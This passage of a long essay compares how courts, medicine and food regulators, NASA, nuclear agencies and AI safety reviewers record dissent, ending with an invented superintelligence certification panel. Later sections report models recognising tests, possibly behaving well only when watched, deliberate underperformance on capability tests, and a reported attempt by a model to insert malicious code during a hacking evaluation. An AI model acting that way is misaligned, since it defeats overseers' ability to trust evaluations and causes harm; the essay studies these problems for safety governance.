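| Average citations by federal appeals courts | 144.96 | 1.54 |

The Supreme Court never cited 175 of these 206 dissents. The average implies about 49 citations in total, all to the other 31. Appeals courts, which have to follow the majority, never cited 108 of the 206. In the 60 cases with two or more dissenting opinions, the dissents did a little better, averaging 0.53 Supreme Court citations against 9.93 for the majority.

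Dissents in the appeals courts are even less likely to influence later decisions. Later judges on the same court never cited 72 of the 80 dissents in Epstein and colleagues' sample.

A much larger study, *How to Lose Cases and Influence People* by the political scientists Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson, found almost the same proportion for the Supreme Court. It covered 5,795 dissents from 1937 to 2014. According to SCOTUSblog, later majority opinions cited 923 of them (16%) at least once without criticism. In the smaller sample, 15% of the single dissents received any Supreme Court citation.

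Citations are a poor measure of influence because they can understate or overstate it. *Brown* did not cite Harlan's dissent and *Katz* did not cite Brandeis's, so a count limited to those rulings would miss two of the most celebrated dissents in American history. A count can also overstate influence, since a judge may cite a dissent only for a minor historical fact. Even so, the gap between 0.24 and 7.81 is too wide for such errors to explain.

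Concurrences may be more likely than dissents to become majority law. In majority opinions from the 2016 to 2018 terms, Empirical SCOTUS counted 111 citations to concurrences from earlier cases and 83 to dissents, plus 20 to opinions that were partly both. The citations clustered in cases where the court overruled a precedent or considered doing so. They didn't always follow political lines. Elena Kagan, a liberal, cited dissents by Antonin Scalia, a conservative, seven times.

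### Which dissents later majorities use

Smelcer (2015), in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, studied dissents from cases since 1946 that the Supreme Court later overruled, and paired each dissent with the overruling opinion. She reasoned that these dissents had the best chance of success because later judges are most likely to use an old dissent when they overrule the decision it opposed.

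The majorities that overruled earlier cases cited only 74 of the 180 dissents from those cases. They cited 46 with approval, 26 neutrally, and two to reject their reasoning. At least 15 later majorities adopted the dissenter's reasoning, at least nine of them explicitly, as Kennedy did in *Lawrence*. When a majority cited the dissent, it typically discussed it in only about 160 words.

Later majorities were more likely to cite a dissent if its authors had been ideologically close to them, which suggests that judges look for allies more than for new ideas. They were also more likely to cite dissents that used simpler language or relied on precedents the court still used often. A third of the 180 dissents had received no Supreme Court citation before the overruling, so a dissent can be useful even after going uncited for years.

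*When Dissents Matter* (Corley, Steigerwalt and Ward, 2023) uses justices' private papers and original data to study how dissents affect majority opinions, both in the same case and years later. It finds that majorities respond to dissents that particularly threaten their opinions, and that careful arguments can persuade them.

Hinkle and Nelson tested whether judges are more likely to use memorable dissents. They counted words with negative emotional meaning and words that rarely appear in Supreme Court opinions, such as "umbrella" and "rainstorm" in Ginsburg's dissent on voting rights. Dissents with more of either were more likely to influence later majority opinions. O'Connor's 1983 abortion dissent had 55 negative words and 126 rare ones, compared with averages of 27 and 31. Neither positive words nor omitting the customary "respectfully" before "I dissent" made a significant difference.

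This gives some support to Kiefel's concession that rudeness may help later judges notice a dissent, although a word can be negative without being rude. But justices probably write with more feeling in important cases, which are also more likely to come back to the court. Vivid language could therefore accompany a dissent's influence without causing it.

### The dissents nobody remembers

Anyone who learns about dissents from *Plessy*, *Olmstead* and *Bowers* will overestimate how often dissenters turn out to be right. This is *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Law students read Harlan because his view later prevailed, but they rarely read the thousands of dissents that changed nothing or the ones that now look worse than the rulings they opposed.

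No later majority has adopted the dissent in *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938). Missouri had no law school for black students and offered to pay for Lloyd Gaines, a black graduate, to study in another state. Six justices held that the state had to give him an equal legal education within its borders. James McReynolds dissented, joined by Pierce Butler. He argued that Missouri had long believed separate schools were best for its people, and that the ruling might force it to close its law school or abandon segregation. He thought abandoning segregation would harm both races. The court went much further against segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954).

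McReynolds could as plausibly claim to be following his conscience as Harlan could, and he too was predicting the effects of a ruling. Readers also can't identify the good dissents by who wrote them. Butler was one of the four dissenters in *Olmstead*, and the law later accepted his position on wiretapping, but it rejected the position on race he took when he joined McReynolds in *Gaines*.

Together, the two largest studies give a very rough estimate of how often dissents succeed. The 180 dissents that Smelcer matched to a later overruling equal about 3% of the 5,795 that Hinkle and Nelson collected, and the 15 whose reasoning a later majority adopted equal about one in 390. The studies cover different years, recent dissents have had little time to succeed, and Smelcer's count of adoptions is a minimum. But even if the true adoption rate were ten times higher, about 97 dissents in 100 would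 never become the court's reasoning.

This doesn't mean that 97 dissenters in 100 were wrong. Courts keep many bad precedents because people rely on them, and they never get a suitable case for reconsidering others. The American rate also doesn't apply to every court, since Dunoff and Pollack found little evidence of such reversals at international ones. The useful figure for a safety panel would be how often its dissenters predicted a failure that then happened, but no court collects comparable data.

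### Whether the text made the difference

A dissent that matches a later ruling may have helped cause it, or the dissenter may only have reached early a view that others would have come to anyway. The legal scholar David Cole, whom Empirical SCOTUS quotes, mostly takes the second view. He thinks "history, not rhetoric or cogency", determines which dissents become law, though he allows that a persuasive dissent can contribute to the change.

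*Brown* is good evidence for Cole's view. Black Americans already knew, without Harlan's dissent, that segregation was meant to degrade them, and Warren reached the result by a different argument from Harlan's. Courts also abandon precedents from which nobody dissented. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that in 2026 the court overturned *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from dismissal at will. All nine justices had agreed on the result in 1935, so critics of the decision had to make their argument elsewhere, as Scalia did in his lone dissent in a 1988 case about independent prosecutors.

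The dissent's text probably mattered more in *Ledbetter*. Ginsburg identified the exact wording that caused the problem and told Congress it could fix it, and legislators repeated her argument within months. But civil rights groups were already pressing for a new law, and the bill could not get through the Senate until after an election.

Stevens's dissent in *Bowers* helped Kennedy justify overruling that decision in *Lawrence* only 17 years later, though it probably didn't win him any extra votes. Kennedy wrote that *Bowers* "was not correct when it was decided", and he could quote a justice who had explained why at the time. Without a dissent on the record, defenders of an overruled decision can more easily say that nobody could have known better.

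## Published disagreement in scientific and safety bodies

Several scientific and safety agencies let outvoted experts put their reasons on record, much as courts let outvoted judges write dissents. These experts disagree mostly about facts, so later evidence can sometimes show who was right.

### New medicines

A committee of experts at the European Medicines Agency advises the European Commission on whether a new medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. Companies can't sell the medicine across the EU until the Commission authorises it, so the committee's work looks a lot like what a certifying panel would do.

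Under the European Medicines Agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), the committee seeks consensus first. If that fails, an opinion needs the votes of more than half of all members entitled to vote, including those who are absent. Members who disagree must explain why in writing, whereas German constitutional judges can choose whether to write a dissent. The committee names the dissenting members in its opinion, attaches their reasons and publishes them. The rules call these statements "divergent positions".

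Members from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have no vote, but the committee still attaches their divergent positions, so they can put a warning on record.

The voting rule favours caution. Each of the 27 member states appoints one member, and the committee can add five more for their expertise. With all 32 seats filled, a positive opinion needs 17 votes, and anything less counts as a negative opinion. In April 2012 the committee voted on Glybera, a gene therapy for a rare inherited disorder that fills the blood with fat and can inflame the pancreas. Sixteen members voted in favour and 15 against, so the opinion was negative by one vote. The committee reconsidered that July and recommended Glybera for patients with severe or repeated attacks of pancreatitis. The Commission approved it later that year. Hardly anyone used it, and the manufacturer let the authorisation lapse in 2017, so it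 never became clear which side had been right.

A company that gets a negative opinion can ask for a re-examination, led by a different committee member. The re-examination can cover only the points the company raises and the data the committee already had. The company can argue from the divergent positions of members who wanted to approve the medicine. Members who think the committee has approved something dangerous cannot request a re-examination, though the committee can act later if safety problems appear.

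The members also serve renewable three-year terms, and governments appoint most of them. By Dunoff and Pollack's reasoning, signing a dissent should therefore be risky. The rules tell governments not to give members instructions that conflict with their work, but a government that disliked a member's position could choose someone else when the term ended.

### Bisphenol A and a potato

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses food risks, partly through panels of scientists. EU law requires it to include any minority opinions whenever it publishes a panel's opinion.

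One of these concerned bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and the linings of food cans. In September 2010 an EFSA panel decided to keep the safe daily intake at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member wrote a minority opinion. The member agreed with nearly everything in the panel's opinion, including that the newest studies weren't good enough to justify a lower limit, but thought those studies raised enough doubt that EFSA should call the limit temporary.

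In January 2015 EFSA cut the limit to 4 micrograms and called it temporary. In 2023 it cut the limit again because of evidence about the immune system, this time to 0.2 nanograms, which is 20,000 times lower.

The later cuts to the limit strongly support the dissent, but the member had asked for a label rather than a lower limit, and nothing suggests that the minority opinion caused the cuts. EFSA had new studies and new methods by then. The 2023 limit is not settled, because the European Medicines Agency and Germany's risk-assessment institute disagreed with how EFSA reached it. The 2010 opinion did give readers an accurate idea of how firm the old limit was.

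Another EFSA dissent mattered in court. In 2009 two EFSA panels jointly advised that antibiotic-resistance genes in genetically modified plants were unlikely to cause harm, and two members of one panel wrote minority opinions. The European Commission then approved Amflora, a modified potato that contained such a gene, without first taking the new advice back to the committees of national representatives that had split over earlier drafts of the approval. Hungary sued, and in December 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the approval. The court found that the Commission had skipped a required step and that the representatives might have voted differently if consulted again, partly because the 2009 advice was less certain than earlier advice and came with minority opinions.

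### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for employees who think it has taken a wrong position on safety. An employee submits a *differing professional opinion* in writing. Three people, one of them chosen from names the employee suggests, examine it and report to a senior manager, who must decide and give the employee a written answer. A dissatisfied employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. The agency publishes a short summary of the outcome, and it can release the whole file if the employee wants this and the file contains nothing sensitive. The agency's rules forbid retaliation against the employee.

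Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in July 2013. The plant's owner had reported that three nearby faults could shake the ground harder than one of the earthquakes assumed in the plant's design. Peck argued that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed that they still met the terms of their licence. The reviewers disagreed because they thought the faults would shake the plant no harder than another, stronger earthquake the agency had already considered. The agency rejected Peck's appeal in September 2014, and the reactors kept running.

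The Associated Press had reported on the document a few weeks before the agency released it. Peck's case supports the earlier point about leaks and Sherry's plan for the Supreme Court. The public was going to hear about the objection anyway, and for a while they heard it without the agency's answer.

The agency's five commissioners can dissent too. In February 2012 they voted four to one to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first such licences in the United States since 1978. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented. He wanted a binding condition that, before starting up, the reactors would have any safety improvements arising from the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant 11 months earlier. He wrote that he couldn't support a licence issued "as if Fukushima had never happened". His colleagues thought the agency could order improvements later through its usual powers.

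A month later, the agency issued orders based on the accident, and they covered the new Vogtle reactors, which began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Jaczko lost the vote but got some of what he wanted, probably because the agency was already working on the orders. His dissent is unusually easy to check because he accepted that the reactors could be safe and named the condition that would have won his vote.

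### Spacecraft

In January 2003 a piece of foam insulation hit the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch and damaged its wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. *Columbia* broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. Investigators blamed NASA's culture as well as the foam, and NASA later wrote a dissent procedure into its management rules.

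Under NASA's rules, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. If there is time, the dissenter and the people who favour the decision write one document together. It contains the facts they agree on, both positions with the reasons for them, and what each side recommends. It then goes to the next level of management, which has to decide. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. The rules don't require NASA to publish any of this, and managers know who dissented because the dissenter helped write the document.

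Courts have no equivalent of the joint document. A dissent and the majority opinion often describe the same case so differently that readers have to work out for themselves what the judges disagree about. Two engineers who have to sign one list of agreed facts will probably discover where they disagree before their managers read anything.

Before the space shuttle *Discovery* flew in July 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recorded their dissent against launching it because foam could still break off from some parts of its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They said publicly that their objection was about losing the spacecraft, and they didn't take the matter further because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

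*Discovery* flew safely, and NASA later redesigned those parts of the tank. The safe flight is poor evidence that the two officials were wrong. A one in 100 chance of losing the shuttle would have been a very good reason not to launch, but the flight would still have gone well 99 times out of 100. Assessing how often safety dissents are right would require many similar decisions or a close look at the near misses.

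### Scientific panels

Scientists who write reports together usually look for wording that everyone can accept. Dang (2023) argues in *Minority Reports* that this loses information. One example is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate science. Contributors couldn't agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, so they left it out of the projection, which was well below what scientists later observed. Readers could easily have mistaken the agreed figure for a best estimate, when it was partly a product of disagreement.

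Dang thinks groups that can't agree should publish a majority report and a minority report, and uses the US Supreme Court as a model. She considers three worries, including that this would give fringe views a platform. She answers that a group will be less likely to produce fringe reports if its members respond to reasons and care about the truth. That seems right, but it means that avoiding fringe reports depends mostly on whoever chooses the members.

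Dang also cites a 2014 study in which Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest disagreement among scientists reduced public support for environmental policy. This finding is closer to Naurin's expectation about expert committees than to the mixed results for courts. She replies that hiding real disagreement gives people who deny climate change something to expose.

Between 1977 and 2013, the US National Institutes of Health gathered panels to answer disputed medical questions, such as how to manage hepatitis B. It followed the court model by letting panel members publish a minority report with the majority's. Dang reports that the programme produced more than 160 consensus reports and only three minority reports. The programme tended to choose people who hadn't publicly taken sides, which may explain some of the agreement. Some members may also have had doubts that they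 didn't think were worth a separate report. As with courts, we can't tell from the low number of dissents how much each explanation contributed.

In 2019 the Many Smiles Collaboration brought together 21 laboratories to test whether people's facial expressions affect their emotions, for example whether smiling makes someone happier. Psychologists had argued about this for years, and the organisers deliberately recruited believers, critics and people with no firm view. They agreed beforehand that the paper would give the majority's opinion and that anyone with a substantial objection to the methods, analysis or results could publish a dissent as a supplement to it.

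After testing nearly 4,000 people, the collaboration concluded that copying a happy face, or moving the face into a smile on instruction, could increase feelings of happiness or even start them. Nobody published a dissent, because the remaining disagreements were small enough to describe in the paper. The organisers said the plan had still helped, because collaborators were confident they would get credit even if they disagreed with the result. In most joint papers, a scientist who can't accept the conclusion has to take their name off.

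This is only one project, with no comparison group, and psychologists who agree to work with their critics may be unusually easy to work with. But the project is some evidence against Luchaire's fear that people who can dissent will stop looking for common ground.

### Reviews of AI companies' risk reports

Some AI companies now publish risk reports arguing that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Each company is judging its own product, with no panel to vote on it, so the closest thing to a dissent is a critical review by someone who has seen the evidence.

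The AI company Anthropic published the first full example in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who worked at the company, signed one. The other, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and agreed with the company's assessment.

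Anthropic (2025) removed some passages from the public version because they were commercially sensitive or could help people misuse the models, but it let both sets of reviewers read them. The company explained that its safety policy didn't yet require the report. Disagreement from METR would not have required any changes.

METR was more critical in 2026. In February, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying heavily on a survey of 16 employees. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

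METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do this kind of research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A court would call this a concurring opinion, and it was arguably more useful than a dissent. People who knew only that METR agreed would have thought the survey was sound, and Anthropic might have used the same method for a more capable model.

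METR also found a way to show what a review had changed. It often sends comments while the company is still revising, so a successful objection could disappear from view, as a successful draft dissent does. For the February report, METR published one review of the original text and another that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended reading the first review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In March, METR (2026) had also published reviews of two versions of a report on sabotage by the same model.

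### Vetoes and redactions

A reviewer who depends on a company for access has less freedom than a judge. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. The reviewers said that Anthropic had removed nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but outsiders might never learn of a review that a company vetoed, so published reviews can't show how often a veto matters.

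The terms for independent evaluators then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. For its next reviews, METR let Anthropic remove non-public information, but could tell readers whenever something was removed and whether its findings depended on it.

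The most recent of these reviews, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models had been low in mid-July. It disagreed about Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed by then.

METR and Anthropic disagree partly about wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up in its research from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Only someone who had read both versions could have made this objection.

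METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, shows how redaction limits what readers can verify. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from using it. METR could publish its conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on social media that he agreed with many of the conclusions and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

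METR reported that its team wasn't unanimous either. Most members thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is probably more informative than a vote count would have been.

Timing is another weakness. A court publishes its dissents on the day of the ruling. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's disagreement about the threshold became public almost four months later.

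Reviewers may also soften what they write, because they will need the companies' cooperation again. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, relied on the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The risk resembles the "collegiality cost" that Epstein and colleagues described, except that a judge with life tenure doesn't need the majority's permission to see the next case. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could reduce the problem by ordering reviews itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the trust can now order reviews of risk reports but hadn't done so for the August one.

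Critics without special access can publish whatever they like. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* questions how Anthropic decided that one of its models couldn't replace expert researchers on chemical or biological weapons, and urges the company to commission independent assessments. Nobody at Anthropic could veto the review, but MCNAIR had to work from public documents, so Anthropic could always answer that MCNAIR hadn't seen the important evidence.

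Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists in its contents a review by Claude, the company's own AI model. An AI reviewer can read a long report quickly and needs no outside access. But it is hard to call Claude independent, because Anthropic trained it and the report is about whether models like it can be trusted.

### The two international AI panels

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and experts nominated by about 30 countries, the EU and the UN advise him. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, Bengio and the report's staff try to get these advisers to agree. If the advisers can't agree, he decides. They then see a nearly final version, and the report can note any dissenting views that remain, according to the UK government's *International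 scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel* (2024).

Under the same rules, the report should describe disagreements among AI researchers generally, which are easy to confuse with dissents. A sentence such as "experts disagree about how soon this could happen" describes the field without showing whether any adviser thinks the report itself is wrong about something.

The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. A few months earlier, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed that the panel's procedures include notes of dissenting opinions. It also proposed letting a political council change the wording of the panel's report by a two-thirds vote. Dissents would have been especially useful then, because a scientist could have recorded what the politicians had changed.

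The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) has a disclaimer that the text represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. It describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". At least one member may well disagree with something, but the disclaimer doesn't identify who or about what. This protects every member from blame for any particular sentence, but readers can't tell which sentences to doubt. The panel could still change this before its first full report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

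### Who has to answer

The table compares the main procedures.

| Body | Is the author named? | What is published? | Who must reply? | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Yes | The reasons, with the opinion | Nobody, under the rule on divergent positions | None directly, but a refused company can use them |
| EFSA | Yes | The minority opinion, with the panel's | Nobody | None directly, but one helped overturn an approval in court |
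| Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff | Yes, within the agency | A summary, and sometimes the full file | A senior manager | The manager can change the agency's position |
| NASA | Yes, within NASA | Nothing routinely | The next level of management | Can stop a decision if a manager agrees |
| Many Smiles | No dissents written | Any dissent, with the paper | Nobody | None |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Sometimes individuals, otherwise METR | The review, after any redactions | Nobody | Anthropic has revised reports |
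| International AI Safety Report | Unclear | Dissenting views can be noted | The chair decides on differences | The chair can change the text |
| UN panel on AI | No | A general disclaimer | Nobody | None visible |

The bodies that always publish dissents don't require anyone to answer them. Two others guarantee an answer but may keep the dissent private. A practical reason for the difference is that members of a European panel have already argued with the dissenter before they vote, while a nuclear inspector may never have met the manager who made the decision. But readers of a European minority opinion often can't tell whether the majority had a good answer to it.

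A duty to reply also needs a deadline, or some power to delay the decision until the reply comes. NASA's managers had to address O'Connor's and Scolese's objections before *Discovery* could launch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about 14 months to give Peck its final answer and let Diablo Canyon operate throughout.

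## What a written dissent would add to a certification of superintelligence

No panel has ever voted on a certification of superintelligence, so a hypothetical case is the easiest way to show what a written dissent would add.

### An invented certification

The panel, the system and the votes in this case are invented, but the research the members cite is real. A law bans superintelligence but lets companies build smaller versions for testing. One company wants to build a superintelligent system called Tern and asks a panel of nine scientists to certify that Tern can be safe and controllable.

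The company submits a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised, evidence-based argument that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Nuclear and aviation companies already write safety cases. In a safety case, the company defines what counts as safe enough, argues that the system meets that standard, gives the evidence, and states the conditions under which the argument holds (its *scope*). Reviewers are supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

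A developer can argue that a weaker model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Nobody could say that of a superintelligent system, so Tern's developer has to show that the safeguards would hold, or that Tern wouldn't use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still write that "alignment is not solved".

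The company's main evidence is 10,000 test runs in which the smaller version of Tern could have done something forbidden, such as turning off the software that monitors it, but never did. When *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.03% here. Seven members find this convincing, and the panel certifies Tern by seven votes to two.

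The two dissenters have read the model's written reasoning and found that in 9,600 of the runs, or 96%, it considered whether it was in a test. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, those runs are no evidence of what it does when it doesn't suspect one. That leaves 400 useful runs, which puts the dissenters' limit at 3/400, or 0.75%, 25 times the majority's. If Tern had a million chances a day to do something forbidden, it would do so at most 300 times a day by the majority's limit, and at most 7,500 times by the dissenters'.

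The 96% comes from a test of a real model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered whether it was under evaluation in that share of runs. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

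According to the same report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can do this could presumably also recognise a test without writing that it had, so even the count of 400 remaining runs may be too high.

Anthropic and AISI have already had a version of this argument. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software during an AISI test of hacking ability. Newer models did far less of this in later experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested better training may have helped, while AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.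 AISI had given the same warning about its own finding that two other Claude models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research.

The seven members of the majority could also cite research, such as the experiments reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). In one, researchers added thoughts about being in a test to the written reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, and this had at most small effects on the models' answers. But in another, the same kind of change affected how often models acted covertly, and in a third, the effects varied in size and direction between models. The majority could add that Tern might also suspect tests in ordinary use, and so behave well there, at least until it found good evidence that a situation was real.

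A model can also behave badly while suspecting that it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July incident and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence. If the Tern dissenters are right, a failed test would therefore count against the system even if the model suspected a test, but a passed one would count for much less.

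### What the public would know

Suppose one dissenter designs tests of AI models for a living and the other receives research money from a rival company. The table shows what readers could find out on the day of the ruling.

| Question | Signed dissent | Anonymous dissent | Vote count only | Sealed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the panel agree? | No, it split 7–2 | No, it split 7–2 | No, it split 7–2 | Unknown |
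| Why did two members object? | The model suspected a test in 96% of runs | The same | Unknown | Unknown |
| Do they know the subject? | One designs such tests | Unknown, though colleagues may guess | Unknown | Unknown |
| Do they have a stake? | One has money from a rival | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| What would change their minds? | An experiment they describe | The same | Unknown | Unknown |

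If the panel published only the vote count, people would supply their own reasons for the dissent. The company's supporters could say the two dissenters were really worried about unemployment, and its opponents could say the dissenters had found a way for Tern to escape.

An anonymous dissent would preserve most of the argument, because anyone with the test logs can count the 9,600 runs. The dissenter's name matters more for claims readers can't check, such as an impression from years of testing that models are getting better at spotting tests.

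The reasons also affect how strong the vote is as evidence. In the earlier invented example, each vote to certify tripled the odds that a system was controllable, each vote against divided them by seven, and nine independent votes that split 7–2 made control 98% likely. But if all seven members of the majority relied on the same test runs, and both dissenters on the same doubt about them, the nine votes would count as only two independent ones. The odds of control would then be 3 to 7, a probability of 30%. The right figure is probably somewhere between the two, and readers can't estimate it without the reasons on both sides.

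### What readers could do with the reasons

The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute calls for consensus among scientists generally, and nine people are a small sample. Suppose the panel had been picked at random from all qualified researchers. If 90% of them thought Tern was safe, there would be a 23% chance of two or more dissenters. If only 60% thought so, there would also be a 23% chance that at least seven of the nine would vote to certify. So a 7–2 vote could easily come from a field that mostly agrees or from one that is badly divided.

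Someone could use the dissent to ask the rest of the field whether clean results mean much if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs. If most specialists in testing answered no, the seven votes would not reflect a broad consensus, regardless of the panel's rules.

The dissent would also show exactly what the two members dispute. They accept the company's statistics and its count of the runs, and reject only the inference that a system that behaves well in tests will behave well in use.

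The closest real parallel to a written dissent is a challenge to a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, a model would have to be as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and also understand its own situation. It said its tests showed that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the clarity of the argument and wrote three *counter-cases* against parts of it.

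One objection was that the tests couldn't show that Gemini lacked the abilities, partly because nobody had ruled out deliberate underperformance. Barrett and colleagues thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth at all. In 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. DeepMind could answer the objection about underperformance with better tests, but no test of Gemini would answer the one about stealth. A reader who knew only that the reviewers were dissatisfied couldn't tell which kind of answer to ask for.

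The Tern dissenters can also say what would prove them right. Researchers have already altered models' awareness of tests by intervening in the models' internal activity. The company could repeat 2,000 of its runs while suppressing the model's suspicion that it is being tested. If forbidden actions appeared, the dissenters would have been right to distrust the original results. If none appeared, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.15%, a fifth of the dissenters' figure, although they could fairly ask whether the suppression had worked.

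A prediction like this has to specify its measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of studying test awareness in open models and found that their results were barely correlated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes a figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, much lower than AISI's 96%. It is the share of transcripts from Anthropic's own automated audit in which tools that read the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice. The two figures come from different tests as well as different measures. If a panel had agreed to reopen a case when the model "shows awareness in more than half of runs", AISI's figure would have triggered the review and Anthropic's would not. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how far this awareness changes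 the model's behaviour, which is what the dissenters' experiment would measure.

Dissenters can also describe the narrower certification they would have supported. The two might have accepted Tern on an isolated network with 50 named users. Scope is easy to leave vague. DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment", and Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that expires once a developer adds more than 10% to the original training computation, or after a year's worth of expected improvements in how people use the model. The dissenters could argue for tighter limits than these, and the panel might adopt them even while outvoting the two on the main question.

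Finally, the panel could treat the dissenters' prediction as a ground for reopening the case. Barrett and colleagues think a developer should specify in its safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it. But a developer, unlike a dissenter, has an obvious reason to choose a condition that will probably never occur.

### Disagreement over facts

The dispute over Tern is about a fact, unlike most disputes between judges. In *Law and the Epistemology of Disagreements*, the legal scholar Alex Stein (2018) examines what a tribunal should do when its members disagree about a fact. He borrows an example in which two colleagues glance at a restaurant bill and agree to split it. One calculates that they owe $26 each, and the other $30. They saw the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic, so neither can reasonably stay as confident as before. Stein calls a colleague's answer *second-order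 evidence* because it bears on how reliable one's own reasoning is.

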